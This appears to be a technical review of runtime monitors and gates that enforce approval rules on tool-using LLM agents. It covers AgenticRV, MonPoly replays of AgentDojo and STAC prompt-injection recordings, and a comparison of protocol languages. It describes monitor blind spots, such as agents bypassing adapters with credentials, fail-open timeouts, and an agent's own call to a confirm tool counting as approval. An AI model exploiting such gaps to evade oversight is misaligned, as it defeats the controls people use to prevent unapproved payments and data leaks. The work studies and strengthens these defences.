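A confirmation button protects a customer only if the monitor receives the customer's confirmation and can block the next tool call until it arrives. Every monitor depends on such conditions, and two studies from October 2026 examine them. Ferrando built AgenticRV, a Python package that connects existing monitors to an agent's tools and messages, and worked out when such a monitor can prevent a violation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded agent runs through MonPoly, a temporal-logic monitor, and shows how much less a monitor can check when the recordings omit approvals and times.

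### Events that a monitor can stop

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's theory by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. Two rules from the paper, both safety properties, show why this matters. One forbids a login for at least three time units after a failed attempt, and the other requires a delivery within three time units of every request.

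The monitor can enforce the login rule by counting clock ticks and blocking any login that comes too soon after a failed attempt, even though it can't undo the failed attempt or stop the clock. It can't enforce the delivery rule, just as a gate can't make the company pay within 24 hours of approval. The monitor can't keep the deadline from passing, and halting the system early would stop a run that could still deliver on time.

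A rule is therefore enforceable only if every violation happens at an event the monitor controls. Formally, every run that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make legal and that doesn't end in an event the monitor can only observe. In the refund system, the monitor controls the payment request but only observes the supervisor's decision and the passing of time, so it can enforce "no payment without approval" but not "the supervisor decides within a day".

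### Held and observed events in AgenticRV

For each framework or protocol, AgenticRV has an adapter that converts activity into events in a common format. Each monitor receives only the fields its rules need. One monitor might read true-or-false values such as "approved", while another reads the full text of a report. AgenticRV translates the monitors' verdicts into a shared vocabulary (permit, reject, inconclusive or error), and the company sets a policy for when verdicts conflict or are missing. RV4Chatbot already kept monitors separate from chatbot platforms in this way. AgentSpec enforces rules written in its own language, whereas AgenticRV allows each monitor to use a different language.

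At some points, an adapter can hold an operation until the monitors have answered. It can then allow, block, replace or log the operation. At others, it only reports what happened:

| Adapter | Operations it can hold | Events it only observes |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | start of a workflow, explicit changes to its state, guarded tool calls | steps in the workflow, chosen routes, model calls, checkpoints, retries, errors |
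| MCP | connection set-up, tool calls, reading of resources | results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | discovery of agents, outgoing messages, task requests, cancellation requests | status updates, artifacts, responses, failures |

LangGraph may report which route a run takes through the workflow, but AgenticRV can block only the guarded tools along that route, not the route itself. Over A2A, a company can stop a refund request before it leaves, but once a remote payments agent has the request, the company sees only the status updates that come back. The MCP and A2A adapters also have a passive mode, in which the call can't be stopped even when an event is labelled "before".

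### Runs that look alike

Control is of little use if the monitor has too little information to judge the call. Let *H* be the set of traces that can occur, obs(τ) what the monitor sees of trace τ, and *b*(τ) the correct answer, such as whether the trace still satisfies the rule. Ferrando calls an observation sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in *H*:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

A monitor can judge every run correctly if, and only if, runs that give it the same information deserve the same verdict. Suppose the supervisor approves a refund for customer 17, and the agent then pays either customer 17 or customer 18. A monitor that receives only event names receives "approve, pay" in both cases, so it must give both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. A gate with the same information can still refuse both payments, which is safe but blocks the legitimate one.

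Removing even irrelevant events can change a verdict. Suppose a rule accepts an approval only if it is among the last six events. If the monitor no longer receives diagnostic events, it counts fewer events after an approval, so it may accept an old approval that it would otherwise have rejected.

Ferrando tested the condition on a workflow that handles security incidents. A LangGraph tool records approvals, and an MCP tool sends reports to outsiders. Each report needs an approval for the same incident. Scripts made eight reporting requests, two of them legitimate. One monitor checked the destination and text of each report throughout, while Ferrando varied what the other, a temporal monitor, could see:

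| What the temporal monitor saw | Improper reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident's identity | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only | 0 | 2 |

Without the incident's identity, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as permission to report on incident B. It blocked everything when it received only MCP events, because approvals happen in LangGraph. The monitor counted only a completed call to the approval tool, so a statement in a request's arguments that it had approval had no effect.

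### Attempts and effects

If an agent requests an unapproved payment and the gate blocks it, the request has happened but the payment has not. Whether the trace now contains a violation depends on the rule. The request permanently violates "the agent never requests an unapproved payment", but it does not violate "the company never makes an unapproved payment".

A monitor for the stricter rule stays in its violation state after the first violation, so a gate that blocks whenever the monitor reports a violation would reject all later requests, even after the supervisor has approved. Blocking them all may be right if the company wants to abandon the task after one bad attempt, but it doesn't show that the later requests are unsafe. Resetting the monitor after each rejection doesn't solve the problem in general, because the reset could erase the record of an approval or revocation that still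 matters.

A gate that allows recovery releases a requested effect *x* only if *ux* is in *L*, where *u* is the sequence of completed effects and *L* is the set of permitted sequences. A blocked request leaves *u* unchanged, so a valid request can succeed later. A separate log can record the blocked request for auditors. An RML monitor's "false" verdict is final, so to use one as a recoverable gate, a developer would have to check each call on a copy of the monitor's state and discard the copy if the verdict is false.

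*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) also judges a gate by the effects it lets through. Schneider's limit still applies, so a gate can enforce only safety properties. Ray proved that a gate that never interferes with a compliant run can enforce only the safety properties it can check with the memory and facts available to it. Such a gate has to decide at once whether to release a payment and can't reverse it afterward, whereas a stronger mechanism could hold the payment until a confirmation arrives.

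Other systems delay an action's effects to gain time for a decision. *Kairos* (2026) holds an agent's outgoing requests at the system boundary and lets the agent continue with placeholder results on a separate copy of the data. If the system later approves the requests and changes, it sends the requests and applies the changes. Otherwise, it discards them. It must also notify the agent of a refusal, or the agent would continue as if, for example, a refused payment had gone through.

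### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proved that every sequence of completed effects satisfies the rule if four conditions hold:

1. Every effect passes through a point where an adapter can hold it.
2. The system makes decisions and carries out effects one at a time, so the monitor judges each request against what has actually happened.
3. A monitor whose answer is compulsory, and arrives before release, rejects every effect that would break the rule.
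4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does block the operation.

The rule holds at the start because nothing has happened yet. A blocked request changes nothing, and a released request has passed the check, so the rule still holds after either one and, by induction, after every later request.

Each condition can fail in an ordinary refund system. An agent with the payment service's credentials can bypass the adapter. If refunds may total at most 100 euros a day, two requests for 60 euros can each pass the check before either payment is complete. A careless translation of events can omit the customer's identity from what the monitor receives. If the monitor responds too slowly, a system configured to "fail open" releases the payment anyway. If the gate replaces an action instead of blocking it, the replacement needs its own check, which the proof doesn't cover.

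In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found gaps of this kind in their own system, which supervises simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. Their rules were correct, but some tools that could produce a restricted effect bypassed the check. They added an automatic test that tries each such tool and checks that it is refused. They also made the monitor record who issued each approval, so that an agent can't satisfy a rule with an approval it issued itself. Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool would need the same protection.

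### Two monitors with different blind spots

In another test, Ferrando combined two monitors on the incident workflow, in which an agent may run a risky repair and then publish a report. Reelay, an existing temporal monitor, allowed a repair only if an approval was at most six steps old and a backup checkpoint at most three. It also rejected reports that the application had labelled as secret. The second monitor, a short hand-written program, checked the report's destination against a list and searched its text for a particular secret key.

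Scripts drove the workflow along seven paths with 34 tool calls, six of which were unsafe:

| Active monitors | Unsafe calls executed (of 6) | Safe calls blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Reelay only | 2 | 0 |
| Report program only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Reelay missed a report to a forbidden address and a secret report that the application had wrongly labelled as harmless. The report program missed a repair without approval and another with an expired approval. As intended, the gate still let the agent publish a harmless report after blocking a repair or a secret report.

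Ferrando chose the paths to expose these blind spots, so the table shows that two different monitors can share control of one workflow. It does not measure how often real agents would misbehave. A language model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, chose the actions in only four further runs, one for each scenario. Three of the scenarios contained a call that the gate was meant to block, and the gate blocked it each time.

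### Fractions of a millisecond

Ferrando also measured how much time AgenticRV adds, using monitors that answer immediately:

| Operation | Time without AgenticRV's monitors | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a LangGraph workflow with one step | 0.22 ms | 0.70 ms for instrumentation, then 0.41 ms for a first monitor |
| Guarded tool call | 0.30 ms | 0.28 ms for a first monitor, 0.87 ms for eight |

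Writing each event to a log added less than 0.1 ms. These figures exclude rule evaluation, network delays and the effect of simultaneous requests. Kekatos and colleagues measured an average of about 5 microseconds per event to evaluate their complete set of rules, and 99% of events took less than 14 microseconds. A monitor that runs on another server or consults a language model would take much longer.

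Developers' time may be the larger burden. For the incident workflow, Ferrando had to guard six tools, select 17 data fields for Reelay, and write 57 lines of code to turn events into the values its formula uses. Connecting Reelay took another 76 lines. Software can check that such a configuration is well formed, but a person has to judge whether the selected fields are sufficient. Ferrando did not measure how long this work takes.

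### Metric first-order temporal logic

MonPoly's rules use metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "Metric" means that a rule can state time limits, and "first-order" means that it can use variables for data such as customers and amounts. With time in hours, a refund rule could be:

```
pay(c, a) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] approve(c, a))
```

MonPoly takes the rule as a description of a violation. `ONCE[0,24]` means "at some point in the last 24 hours", so the formula matches any payment of amount `a` to customer `c` that has no approval for the same customer and amount in that time.

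| Hour | Event | MonPoly's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | supervisor approves 40 euros for customer 17 | no violation |
| 12 | agent pays 40 euros to customer 17 | no violation |
| 20 | agent pays 400 euros to customer 17 | violation, as the amount differs |
| 30 | agent pays 40 euros to customer 17 | violation, as the approval is 30 hours old |

`ONCE`, like "previously" in ordinary temporal logic, doesn't use up the approval, so a second payment of 40 euros at hour 15 would also pass.

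MonPoly can also add up amounts. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a $10,000 limit on each user's withdrawals over 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her and the $12,000 total at the second withdrawal. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in two parts 40 days apart, so he stays within the limit.

MonPoly can read a finished log or a live stream of events. Rules may refer to the future if they set a time limit, such as "a manager approves every published report within six days", but MonPoly then has to wait for later events before it can give a verdict. A gate needs rules about the past, which it can decide immediately.

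The same logic can also be used for enforcement. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) use it in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* to express European data-protection rules, such as "any use of personal data needs earlier consent". For each event, they state whether the enforcing program can observe, suppress or cause it. If a company's software asks the enforcing program for permission before every use of data, the program can suppress improper uses. If the software also offers a function for erasing data, the program can cause an erasure that is due. The WhyEnf tool then checks whether a rule belongs to a class it can enforce with these powers.

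### Replaying AgentDojo and STAC

The replay study applied MonPoly's logic to recorded runs from two security benchmarks, so the researchers could test rules without paying for new runs. In AgentDojo, an agent works on tasks in banking, travel, Slack or an office workspace, and an attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the chain ends in a harmful step.

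They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a certain kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A program assigned tools to these groups by keywords in their names. For AgentDojo, the main analysis used runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Recordings | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
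| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, so a gate enforcing them would interrupt most ordinary banking. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. A formally verified version of MonPoly and an independent monitor, DejaVu, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so a fault in the monitor's software is unlikely to explain the results.

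The keywords had a larger influence. An early list treated "ack" in a tool's name as short for "acknowledge" and counted the tool as an approval. But "ack" also matched "slack", so inviting a user to Slack suppressed every later rule in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of detected attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%. With other reasonable ways of grouping the tools, the monitor flagged 69% to 80% of attacks and 26% to 44% of harmless runs.

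Some harmful runs can't be detected from the order of actions. On a third benchmark, R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of safe ones. Most of its unsafe cases involve bad advice, misinformation or leaked private details, which a monitor can't recognise without judging the text.

### Approvals that nobody could give

The false alarm rate is high mainly because the recordings contain almost no approval events. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains one, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains do. Without them, the temporal rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment, so it does no more than a list of risky tools would. Legitimate banking tasks consist largely of payments, which explains the 79.2% false alarm rate.

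AgentDojo couldn't record an approval even with better logging, because the user writes only one message, at the start, and can't answer the agent's proposals. A user who asks the agent to pay a bill has arguably approved that payment already, but the original request doesn't count as approval under the five rules. STAC's users write 2.6 messages on average, yet only three chains contain a clear permission before the harmful step.

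For comparison, the researchers searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where company policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. Customers send about seven messages per run, and in 52.5% of the runs they give explicit permission before a change. A benchmark that combined such conversations with AgentDojo's attacks could test whether an approval rule separates good payments from bad ones.

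An event with the right name isn't necessarily an approval. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and deletes the entry. The rule counted the agent's own call as an approval and raised no alarm.

None of the recordings has real timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. One rule allowed data to leave only if consent was less than 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted a transfer 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. The test confirms that the logic can express such rules but doesn't show how often agents would break them.

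### Rules about where data came from

The recordings do often contain the recipient of a payment or message, which allows a more precise rule. For example, in both a legitimate banking run and an attack, the agent may make the same calls to read its inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The runs differ only in the provenance, or origin, of the account number, which appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run but only in the text of an email in the attack.

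The researchers therefore replaced "flag every transfer" with "flag a transfer to an account that doesn't appear in earlier account data". For the office workspace, they flagged emails only to addresses that hadn't appeared in a directory entry:

| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | transfers to unknown accounts | 70.0% | 24.0% |
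| Workspace | everything sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | emails to unknown addresses | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These figures are for single rules, so the banking rule flags 44.0% of harmless runs here, less than the 79.2% that all five rules flag together. The banking figures come from only 25 harmless runs, in which false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across all the models in AgentDojo's collection, the provenance rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs.

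The gain is smaller for a complete set of rules. Replacing the general rules with both provenance rules reduced the share of harmless runs flagged across all four kinds of task only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because other rules still flagged many of the same runs. A provenance rule also flags the first payment to any new supplier, even a legitimate one. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm new recipients.

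Recorded provenance can be falsified, so a rule that relies on it needs a trustworthy record. A stricter rule treats an account as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent actually made, which the harness can establish by linking each result to the call that produced it. On the original recordings, this rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as the simpler one, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no difference between them. But the stricter rule withstood every falsification the researchers tried. It can't help if the lookup service is compromised.

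### A record with twelve fields

To make such rules testable, the replay study proposes that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. In a refund system, they would answer these questions:

| Fields | Question they help to answer |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Is the approval still recent enough? |
| `actor` | Did the supervisor issue it, or the agent? |
| `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | What does this call do, to what and for whom? |
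| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where did the account number come from, and is that source trustworthy? |
| `approval_id` | Which approval covers this payment? |
| `session_id` | Did the system know this customer before the conversation began? |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | What did the call change? |

Existing recordings usually contain the tool and the action. A recipient is identifiable in 39% of AgentDojo runs and 58% of STAC chains. Timestamps, approval numbers, sessions, states and trust domains are missing. A harness could record them with little extra work, since it has the information when it handles the call.

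Under Ferrando's condition, even this record may be insufficient for refunds. It has no separate field for the amount, so payments of 40 and 400 euros could look alike unless the harness stores the amount in another field. No fixed list of fields can suit every rule, so a developer has to start from the rule and work out which differences between runs would change its verdict.

### After a blocked call

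A replay can show where a rule would have fired but not what the agent would have done next. An alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, so a gate might have stopped those attacks early or led the agent to try something else. A false alarm in a harmless run would not necessarily have made the task fail, because the agent could have asked for approval and continued. Ray proved that recordings of unguarded runs are in general not enough to determine how many violations a gate would miss and how many proper actions it would block in live use.

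Kekatos and colleagues ran live simulations instead. In each of 400 evacuation missions, a scripted planner had to deliver a casualty's record without access to the rules on who may receive it. Without enforcement, the planner delivered every record but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With enforcement, it broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records. The gate blocked at least one call in 308 missions. Of these, 248 still ended in a permitted delivery, and the other 60 failed because no permitted destination was reachable. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls.

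That planner followed a fixed procedure after each refusal, trying another destination or seeking the missing approval. A smaller test replaced it with Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. When the model faced hidden instructions from an attacker, it reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the gate and in none of 12 with it. Without an attack, the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per run, although only 1 of 12 runs reached a forbidden state with the gate off.

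## What the protocol languages can express and what checking them costs

The protocol language determines which rules are easy to change later and how much work the monitor does for each event. The refund procedure illustrates the differences. The identity service confirms the customer, the agent proposes an amount, the supervisor approves or refuses it, and the agent requests the payment if it is approved.

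### The refund procedure in five notations

The trace expression is the shortest:

```
confirm:propose:(approve:pay:ε ∨ refuse:ε)
```

The session type also names the sender and receiver of each message. It needs an additional `cancel` message so that the payment service learns of a refusal:

```
identity -> agent: confirm .
agent -> supervisor: propose(Int) .
supervisor -> agent: { approve . agent -> payments: pay(Int) . end,
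                       refuse  . agent -> payments: cancel . end }
```

The information protocol, in BSPL and without its opening declarations, lists what each sender must know:

```
Identity -> Agent:    Confirm[out id key, out customer]
Agent -> Supervisor:  Propose[in id key, in customer, out amount]
Supervisor -> Agent:  Approve[in id key, in amount, out decision, out approval]
Supervisor -> Agent:  Refuse[in id key, in amount, out decision, out outcome]
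Agent -> Payments:    Pay[in id key, in customer, in amount, in approval, out outcome]
```

The commitment, in Cupid, states what the company owes:

```
commitment Refund company to customer
create     propose
detach     approve
discharge  pay
```

The temporal formula has three parts. `Y` means "at the previous event", so the last line requires an approval before each payment, with no other payment in between:

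```
G( propose -> O confirm )
G( (approve or refuse) -> Y( (not (approve or refuse)) S propose ) )
G( pay -> Y( (not pay) S approve ) )
```

If the agent requests the payment right after its proposal, a monitor for any of these notations except the commitment can block it. The early payment would count as fulfilling the commitment. If the agent pays 400 euros after an approval for 40, only the information protocol blocks the payment, because the other notations, as written here, don't compare amounts.

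### Four changes to the requirement

Suppose the agent handles any number of refunds at once, and each payment must match its own approval. The information protocol already covers this, because each `id` identifies a separate refund. The commitment does too, provided that its events carry the `id`. The temporal formula needs variables. Without them, it allows a payment after "propose, approve, propose, refuse", even if the money is for the refund that the supervisor refused. With variables, the last line becomes, for every `id` and amount `a`:

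```
G( pay(id, a) -> Y( (not pay(id, a)) S approve(id, a) ) )
```

The trace expression needs variables as well as recursion. Leaving out the identity check, it could be:

```
P = ε ∨ {let id, a; propose(id, a):(P | (approve(id, a):pay(id, a):ε ∨ refuse(id):ε))}
```

Each proposal opens another strand, and the shuffle lets the strands proceed independently. But two proposals could use the same `id` with different amounts. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* found this weakness in a version of trace expressions with parameters. A recursive session type has to finish one refund before it starts the next. The developer can open a separate session for each refund, but then code outside the protocol has to keep the refund numbers distinct.

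If a payment needs approval from both a manager and a finance officer, in either order, the trace expression shuffles the two approvals, and the temporal formula requires both before the payment. In BSPL, `Pay` needs one `in` parameter from each approver, and the commitment's antecedent becomes "both have approved". The session type can't treat the order as a choice, because neither approver knows what the other has done. It can instead make the agent read the manager's approval first, while the finance officer's waits in its own channel. The payment still requires both approvals, but the agent can't react to the finance officer's answer until the manager has replied.

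The languages differ more sharply in whether they can express deadlines. If the company must pay within five days of approval, the commitment's last line becomes `discharge pay[, approve + 5]`, and the formula in metric temporal logic is `G( approve -> F[0,5] pay )`. The other three notations have no clock. A developer can add a timer that sends a `timeout` message, and the trace expression can then specify what happens next, as in `approve:(pay:ε ∨ timeout:escalate:ε)`. However, the length of the wait is then set in the timer's code and doesn't appear in the protocol.

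Finally, messages may arrive out of order. Suppose the supervisor sends the approval to both the agent and the payment service, and the agent's payment request reaches the service before the approval does. Ordered delivery on each channel doesn't prevent this, because the two messages have different senders. A monitor at the payment service that applies the trace expression or the temporal formula in order of arrival wrongly reports a violation. Under the session type, the service leaves the request unread until the approval arrives. BSPL lets the service receive the messages in either order, because its rules restrict only what an agent may send. The company wants the service to wait before confirming a payment, so the BSPL designer would have to make the service's confirmation message depend on the approval.

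### A comparison by the designers of BSPL

Chopra, Christie and Singh reach a much stronger verdict in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*. They compare Scribble, which uses session types, two trace-expression languages (Trace-C and Trace-F), HAPN, a graphical notation of nested state machines, and BSPL. Singh invented BSPL, and all three have worked on extending it. They wrote eight use cases, most of them about buying and selling, and applied seven criteria:

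| Criterion | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | a buyer requests several prices at once | BSPL yes, the others partly |
| Integrity | an offer of jam can't answer a request for figs | BSPL yes, Trace-F and HAPN partly, Scribble and Trace-C no |
| Social meaning | each purchase has its own commitment | BSPL yes, the others partly |
| Concurrency | payment and shipment cross in transit | only BSPL |
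| Extensibility | a seller follows two separate protocols | only BSPL |
| Asynchrony | a sender doesn't wait for the receiver | all except HAPN |
| Unordered delivery | a later message arrives first | only BSPL |

The concurrency example shows why a shuffle isn't enough for separate agents. Both trace-expression languages treat "payment and shipment in either order" as a choice between two sequences. The buyer may then choose to wait for the shipment while the seller waits for the payment, so neither acts. The languages' own analyses therefore reject the protocol.

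These verdicts assume that each agent enforces its own part of the protocol and that the network does not guarantee message order. BSPL was designed for this setting. A single harness that handles every message can accept payment and shipment in either order with an ordinary shuffle. It can also follow two protocols at once with a filter, an operator that makes a trace expression ignore certain events. *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2016) defines the filter operator.

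Chopra and colleagues deliberately left ease of use and tool support out of their comparison, but they cite two others that cover these. HAPN's designers found BSPL to be "more of a core calculus than a usable notation", and the Genoa group found that its own trace expressions were clearly better at supporting agents that adapt themselves. All three comparisons come from people who designed one of the languages they compared.

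### Trace expressions and temporal logic

A formal proof is less open to this objection. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for runtime verification, trace expressions are strictly more expressive than linear temporal logic. Every temporal formula has a trace expression that gives the same verdict after every finite trace, but some trace expressions have no equivalent formula. The possible verdicts are "true", "false" and "inconclusive", and the first two are final, as in RML.

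Take the formula `(not pay) U approve`, where `U` means "until". It requires that the supervisor eventually approves and that nobody pays before then. After a proposal the verdict is inconclusive, an approval makes it true, and a payment before any approval makes it false. The translation has three steps:

1. A known algorithm turns the formula into a finite automaton in which each state carries one of the three verdicts.
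2. Each inconclusive state becomes a named trace expression, and each transition out of it becomes a prefix.
3. A transition to a "true" state continues with the expression `1`, which allows any further events. The translation leaves out transitions to "false" states, so the monitor has no legal move for those events.

The result is `T = other:T ∨ approve:1`, where `other` matches every event except an approval or a payment. Unlike the formula, `T` allows an endless run without any approval. No monitor can detect such a run after finitely many events, so the verdicts for `T` and the formula still agree. If infinite runs count, neither language can express everything the other can.

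To see that the reverse translation fails, suppose the company processes refunds in batches, with some number of proposals, then the same number of approvals, then the same number of payments. A temporal formula becomes a finite automaton, which can't count without limit. A trace expression can compare the numbers in pairs:

```
(propose_or_approve >> PA) ∧ (approve_or_pay >> AP)
PA = ε ∨ propose:(PA · approve:ε)
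AP = ε ∨ approve:(AP · pay:ε)
```

The filter `>>` applies the expression on its right only to events that match the type on its left. `PA` therefore compares approvals with proposals, and `AP` compares payments with approvals.

This version can let a gate release a payment that makes the batch impossible to complete. After two proposals, one approval and one payment, the left side still requires another approval, but the right side no longer allows one. The monitor accepts the payment and rejects only the next event. Ancona and colleagues give an equivalent expression that makes the monitor reject the payment itself.

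The theorem covers only temporal formulas without variables, so it doesn't compare trace expressions with languages such as MonPoly's, which can compare amounts and add them up. Most companies are more likely to need those features than support for batches of unlimited size.

### The cost of checking one event

Checking a trace against a finite automaton takes one lookup per event, however long the trace is. Building the automaton can be much harder. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) shows that deciding whether a finite trace already determines a temporal formula's truth value is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The developer builds the automaton only once, before any agent runs.

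Time limits may add to what a monitor stores. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that a past-time operator without a limit needs constant storage, while one with a limit keeps a set of time intervals that can vary in size. To check "approved within the last 24 hours", a monitor needs only the time of the latest approval. To check "approved between 1 and 24 hours ago", it also has to store approvals from the last hour, which don't count yet. Storage need not grow with the whole trace. An Android monitor in *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) uses only the current and previous steps.

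The time needed to check an event against a trace expression depends on the size of the current term, which can grow as requests remain open. Checking also takes longer when two branches begin with the same event. After an approval, `approve:pay:ε ∨ approve:escalate:ε` leaves two possible terms, and the monitor has to keep both until another event decides between them. The equivalent `approve:(pay:ε ∨ escalate:ε)` leaves only one. RML's rewriting rules are deterministic, which makes monitors faster but the operators less intuitive, according to *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?* (Ancona, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2020). *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) reports that total checking time in experiments usually grew in proportion to the length of the trace, which means the average time per event was roughly constant.

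First-order rules, which have variables for data, can force the monitor to store a growing amount of data. A monitor for "never pay the same invoice twice" has to store every paid invoice. Bauer and colleagues identify rules for which no method can avoid this growth. They also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a trace has made a first-order rule impossible to satisfy. Their monitor never reports a false violation, but it may remain inconclusive after the rule has become impossible to satisfy. Rules that refer only to the past avoid this detection problem.

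The method also affects how much the monitor stores. When Bauer and colleagues ran two monitors on random traces of 100 events, the one that rewrote its formula after each event could accumulate redundant conditions, while their automaton-based monitor stayed roughly the same size. *Reelay* (2026) reports average checking times of 1 to 15 microseconds per event for six first-order rules without time limits, compared with 4 to 37 for DejaVu.

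### Checking without a shared log

These computing requirements apply to a single log in the right order. If several organisations each keep their own log and share no clock, the monitor has to check whether the logs could be combined into a run that the protocol allows. *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2020) proves that this check is NP-hard for protocols similar to message sequence charts, because events in different places can occur in so many orders.

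Weil-Kennedy, Rammal and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata*, turn the protocol into a finite automaton and search the possible orders. Each position in the search records how far the monitor has read in each log and which state the automaton is in. For *n* logs with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓₙ and an automaton with *q* states, the number of positions is at most

(ℓ₁ + 1) × … × (ℓₙ + 1) × *q*

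Checking three logs of 100 events each against a six-state automaton can mean searching up to about 6.2 million positions. The search can stop as soon as it finds one legal order, so it reaches that limit only in bad cases. If the harness had recorded the same 300 events in order, a deterministic automaton would need 300 lookups.

The alternative method checks each log separately before combining them. This takes time proportional to the log's length and shows which participant broke the protocol. Preparing the local checkers can take time exponential in the size of the automaton, but took less than 2 milliseconds in the tests.

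Local checks can't detect when two events are each legal but exclude each other, as in the earlier example of Alice's and Carol's meeting requests. So if the local checks pass, the monitor searches only the parts of the automaton that are consistent with all the logs.

In tests with four automata, the alternative method was faster than the direct search on three of the four sets of logs with local errors, but about 20 to 90 times slower on correct logs. Both methods need finished logs with no lost events, so they are suitable for an audit but not for a gate that must decide before the next payment.

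### The languages side by side

The table lists trace expressions with parameters as one language but separates temporal formulas with variables from those without. "Blocked" assumes the monitor controls the event. The computing resources listed for checking information protocols and commitments are estimates based on how their tools store events, not proven bounds.

| Language | Data | Concurrency | Time | Several roles | What can be blocked | Cost per event |
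|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | only with added variables | a separate path for each order | steps only | one central monitor | any event without a transition | constant |
| Trace expression | parameters | shuffle | no clock | projection, with some monitors grouped | any event that the current term doesn't allow | depends on the term's size |
| Session type | data types, or values with added conditions | separate channels | no clock | projection from a global type | messages out of turn | constant if the type has finitely many states |
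| Information protocol | keys and fixed values | any order the information allows | no clock | each role checks its own messages | sending without the required information | a search of stored messages with the same key |
| Commitment | values in the underlying events | any order | deadlines | debtor and creditor | only actions that the debtor promised to avoid | a query over stored events |
| Temporal formula without variables | none | any order not forbidden | order only | usually one central monitor | breaches of safety rules | constant once compiled |
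| First-order metric formula | variables, and sums in MonPoly | any order not forbidden | time limits | usually one central monitor | breaches that past events reveal | depends on stored data |

Developers can also combine features from several rows. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language for tool calls that adds shuffle and variables to regular expressions. A call may run only if the earlier calls followed by this one form the beginning of an allowed sequence. A policy can leave a gap that the system fills with a generated sub-policy during the run, which helps when the developer can't plan every step. A policy can also include a condition in ordinary language, such as whether a complaint is about a damaged item. A language model judges that condition, so checking the event requires a model call, and the verdict is only as reliable as the model's judgement.
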